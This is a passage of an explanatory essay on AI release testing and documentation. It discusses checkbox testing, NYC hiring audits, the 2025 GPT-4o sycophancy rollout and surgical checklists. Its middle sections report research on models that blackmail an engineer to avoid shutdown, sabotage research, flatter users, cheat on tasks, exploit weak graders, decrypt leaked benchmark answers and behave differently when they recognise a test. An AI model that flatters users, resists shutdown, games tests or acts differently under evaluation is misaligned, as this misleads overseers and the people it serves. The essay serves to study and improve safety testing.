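But documents that agree with one another can all be wrong. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, the other eight participants used DocML, a tool that displayed the card beside the notebook and linked its sections to the code. Six of them kept the card and the notebook consistent, compared with two of the eight who worked without the tool. Yet the DocML group fixed only 9 of the 24 planted errors, one fewer than the other group. Generating every document from one registry also removes a way to catch mistakes, because two teams that keep separate records may discover an error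 when their figures disagree.

Some parts of a document, such as the intended use, are decisions that somebody has to make before the registry can record them. Suppose small businesses have started to use a claims assistant that the insurer approved only for private customers. A program that works out the intended use from the logs would add businesses to the intended users, making an unapproved use official without anybody considering whether the assistant can handle business policies.

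For the same reason, a person needs to write the assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. The registry can show that the assistant pays the wrong amount in 8% of claims, but someone at the insurer has to judge whether that is acceptable, given how large the errors are, whether customers will notice them, and how quickly handlers can correct them. A language model could write a convincing assessment, but then nobody at the insurer would have accepted the risk.

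Google's Model Card Toolkit, a program from 2020, takes statistics directly from code but offers little help with describing intentions, concerns and ethical judgements. Bhat and colleagues suspect that this limit helps to explain the toolkit's poor uptake. They found only one GitHub repository that had used it to produce a model card. DocML instead prompted people to write these sections themselves. Three of its eight users added ethical considerations, while nobody in the comparison group did.

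The insurer can combine both methods by locking the generated fields and putting a name, date and version number on each written judgement. If a later version adds a tool or customer group, the pipeline marks the affected judgements as out of date, and the release gate sends them back to their authors. For version 23, the pipeline can insert the new results for customers who correct the amount of their claim. The head of home claims still has to explain in writing why the remaining errors are acceptable and what would change that decision.

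## Checkbox testing: what it is and whether it weakens safety

Checkbox testing is testing done to show that a test took place, regardless of what it reveals about risk. The head of home claims can have a complete file on version 23 of the claims assistant, with every document up to date and every hash matching, and still know little about the risk, because the file is only as informative as the tests behind it.

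The purpose of a test is hard to observe, so it helps to ask, before the test starts, what staff will do if the result is bad. If they would release the version anyway and learn nothing they could use later, it is a checkbox test.

Useful checklists, minimum standards and regression tests can all look like checkbox testing because they also produce a ticked box. A checklist reminds people of steps they know but might forget, such as pointing a shadow version's payment tool at a test account. A minimum standard sets the level a version must meet before release. A regression test checks that something still works after a change. Each becomes checkbox testing when people use it for show. Staff may fill in the checklist from memory after the release, or managers may set the standard so low that every version meets it. A team may present old regression tests as evidence that a new payment tool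 is safe, although none of the tests uses the tool.

Some cases are harder to classify. The insurer's test that requests a payment of 501 euros has never failed, but it is a real test because a failure would stop the release. A fairness test that a business partner demands may begin as a formality and still uncover a fault that the insurer then repairs. If the insurer hires skilled security testers two days before a launch date that nobody is willing to move, their testing is a checkbox for that release, even if they work hard and write an honest report.

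Critics argue that checkbox testing weakens safety. In their account, a gate checks only that somebody ran a test or that a score reached a threshold, the test covers only part of the hazard, and developers and models adapt to it. People then treat a pass as evidence of safety in general. For this to weaken safety, the pass must also replace caution that people would otherwise have shown, such as a closer look or a slower release.

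### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, but it doesn't require any particular result. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so a ratio of 0.40 would also satisfy the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

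The city began enforcement in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report can therefore mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool, and Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

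The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city had done little to resolve it. The responsible department received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

These findings are better evidence of weak enforcement than of harm from box-ticking, since most of the employers published no audit. Neither investigation measured whether hiring became more or less fair. The findings do show that lawmakers can require a test without attaching consequences to its result.

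There is a reasonable case for requiring an audit without setting a limit on differences between groups. A regulator can check that the audit exists without first deciding how much difference is acceptable, and applicants, journalists and courts can draw their own conclusions from published figures, although publication was rare. An organisation writing its own release policy can also specify the results it requires. The insurer's policy does this and blocks a version that pays too many claims wrongly, so the critics' point about gates applies to badly written ones.

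### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, far more thoroughly than New York's law requires for hiring tools. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Offline evaluations used stored datasets to score the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mainly on harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", spending a lot of time talking to each new model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it.

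The offline evaluations of OpenAI's update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy.

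OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experienced people were uneasy. It released the update, citing users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

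By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please its raters should do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic.

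OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or testers' impressions. The company had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial with volunteers for some updates. It promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

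OpenAI's staff looked at the results and argued about them, so this was not checkbox testing in the strict sense. But the case is strong evidence that tests can miss a hazard the company already knows about. A defender of the tests can reply that every suite is partial, and that one with no measure of flattery may still block the release of a model that helps people build weapons. That is a good reason to keep partial tests, but it doesn't justify treating an untested hazard as small.

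### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when developers train a model on scenarios that resemble a safety test. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

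The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

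Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on cases like this test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so a release gate based on this test alone would have recorded a great success. In situations far from its training, however, the model misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

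Developers are sometimes right to work on raising a test score. If the insurer's developers fix how the assistant handles customers who correct their claims, its score on those tasks ought to rise. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They first tried the obvious fix of training on dilemmas similar to those in the test, but they regard the misbehaviour in the test as a symptom of a much broader problem, which such training probably leaves in place.

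Their better method used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were quite unlike the test, in which the model itself must act. Yet 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this material achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. The model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

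The results come from one company's experiments on older models, but they are direct evidence that two training methods can produce nearly the same score and differ in how well the improvement carries over to other situations.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it infers that it is being tested. Researchers call this inference evaluation awareness. When Anthropic first ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, it measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The rate rose to roughly 8% after its researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal for "this is a test".

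Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task in which they could cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Adding the line lowered Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated much less than other models on a wider set of tests built to tempt it, but it exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice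 did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its performance substantially in opposite directions.

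Differences in the setups help reconcile the two findings. peralice's extra line mentioned agent behaviour, so it hinted at the objective as well as revealing that this was a test. The models and tasks also differed. For a release gate, this means a safety score can be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. It discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether results hold outside the test. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people or models search for failures.

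This is less of a concern for the insurer than for a frontier developer. A test of whether the assistant can subtract an excess mostly measures ability, and there is no obvious reason a model would subtract differently for invented customers. The concern grows when breaking a rule could give the assistant an advantage, such as finishing a task sooner by skipping an identity check.

### What a pass is worth

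Suppose 10% of the insurer's candidate versions have a serious fault. Its tests cover the kinds of situation in which 60% of these faults appear and detect 90% of those, so they catch 54% overall. If every sound version passes, a version that has passed still has a 4.9% chance of being faulty. The tests are worth running because they roughly halve the risk, but the remaining risk is substantial.

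Now suppose the developers tune the assistant until the tests catch only 10% of the faults, but the faults remain. A version that passes then has a 9.1% chance of being faulty, and the test report looks the same as before. A manager who remembers how useful the tests used to be will trust them too much.

It is unclear how often managers make this mistake. The people who approve releases often know that their tests are limited, and some act on that knowledge. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor safety results, but its response to a failure is weak evidence of how it treats a pass. The GPT-4o decision is more relevant because OpenAI weighed good numbers against specific doubts from people and went with the numbers. But it might have released the update even without an A/B test. Researchers could test whether a pass makes people less careful by giving approvers identical transcripts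 with and without a passing score and comparing how many faults they notice.

### What surgical checklists show

Surgery offers the best evidence that ticking boxes can save lives. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the instruments and sponges.

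Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed about 3,700 patients before eight hospitals in rich and poor countries introduced the checklist, and 3,900 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across its hospitals and required each hospital to report publicly how often it used them. Reported use was nearly universal. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

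One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the work. Hospitals in the 2009 study chose to take part, trained their staff and had local teams leading the change. Observers there found that the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. The Ontario study had hospitals' own reports of checklist use but no comparable observations of how well teams used the checklist.

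The difference between the two results may also have causes other than box-ticking. Ontario's hospitals started with a death rate less than half that of the hospitals in the 2009 study, so they had less room to improve, and many may already have been doing most of what the checklist asks. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and some of its gain could have come from other improvements or from staff being watched. The Ontario result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit that would matter to patients, because the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range does exclude a halving like the one in 2009.

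A later randomised trial suggests that the checklist itself can help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Norway's hospitals are also rich and well run, so a low starting risk can't fully explain the Ontario result. How well staff use the checklist probably matters a great deal, but no study described here isolates that effect.

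The comparison with surgery supports mandatory release steps that people already know how to do but sometimes forget, such as confirming that staff can still reach version 22's fallback, which is much like counting sponges in an operation. The comparison gives weaker support to safety tests, which look for faults that nobody has yet described. Developers and models can also learn to pass a test in a way that a patient's body does not learn to pass a checklist.

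### Remedies

A team can choose its tests by first listing possible harms. The insurer would list the ways its assistant could hurt someone, such as paying a stranger, refusing a valid claim, revealing another customer's address, or agreeing with a customer who wrongly believes that a flood is covered. Next to each hazard, it would write the test that covers it, or "none". OpenAI's list for GPT-4o would have shown sycophancy as a known hazard with no launch test, and a named person would have had to accept that gap. The list can't include hazards that nobody has imagined, so a safety case built on it would miss them too.

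Held-out tests, which the developers never see, make it harder to tune a system to the answers. A claims handler outside the team could write 50 new test claims every quarter. But the scores become less reliable as a held-out test is reused. Suppose developers try twenty versions that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and pick the one with the best score on 100 held-out claims. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will typically score about 95% by luck. The developers should choose a version with other tests and use the held-out set once, at the end.

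Keeping the answers secret is harder when the system can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find obscure information online. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Test owners who publish encrypted answers and a way to decrypt them can no longer assume that a model won't do so.

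Developers can reduce evaluation awareness by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and having a candidate model continue from the original opening. This is also meant to broaden test coverage. The method needs many past conversations, so it helps least with a new product or tool.

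Suppressing the awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did, gives a more direct check but may damage the model's other abilities. In a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one participant objects that this makes it hard to learn about the most capable models, because a damaged version is no longer at the frontier. Another expects that a slightly damaged model might still allow a useful comparison. The insurer can't suppress awareness in a hosted model.

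In an adversarial audit, skilled people try to make the system fail. Unlike a fixed test suite, they can follow up on a strange answer, but their results depend on their skill, time and access. Transluce, the non-profit lab examining OpenAI's internal alignment tests, can ask for more access during its six weeks there. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests were refused. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. Finding no problems in an afternoon means very little, so a smaller company's audit report should at least state how long the auditors worked, what they could see and what they tried.

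Teams should also retire saturated tests, which nearly every candidate passes. If the last ten versions all got full marks on the same 60 simple claims, those claims no longer help to compare versions. The insurer can stop counting them in the headline score and work on harder ones. It should keep a few as regression tests, because an old fault can return when the provider changes the hosted model.

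New tests can come from incidents. In its work on the long-running model, OpenAI found that better results on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use. Companies can also look for failures before anyone complains. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. At the insurer, a program could pass a handler any conversations in which customers repeat themselves or object to an amount.

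Tests based on incidents have the problem Kutasov and colleagues identified, because developers will tend to work on the exact cases that went wrong. After version 22 ignored customers' corrections, the insurer could write twenty variants in which customers change the amount, the date or the damaged item. It could give ten to the developers and keep the other ten for someone outside the team. If the repaired assistant handles the first ten but fails the others, the developers have fixed those examples without fixing the underlying fault.
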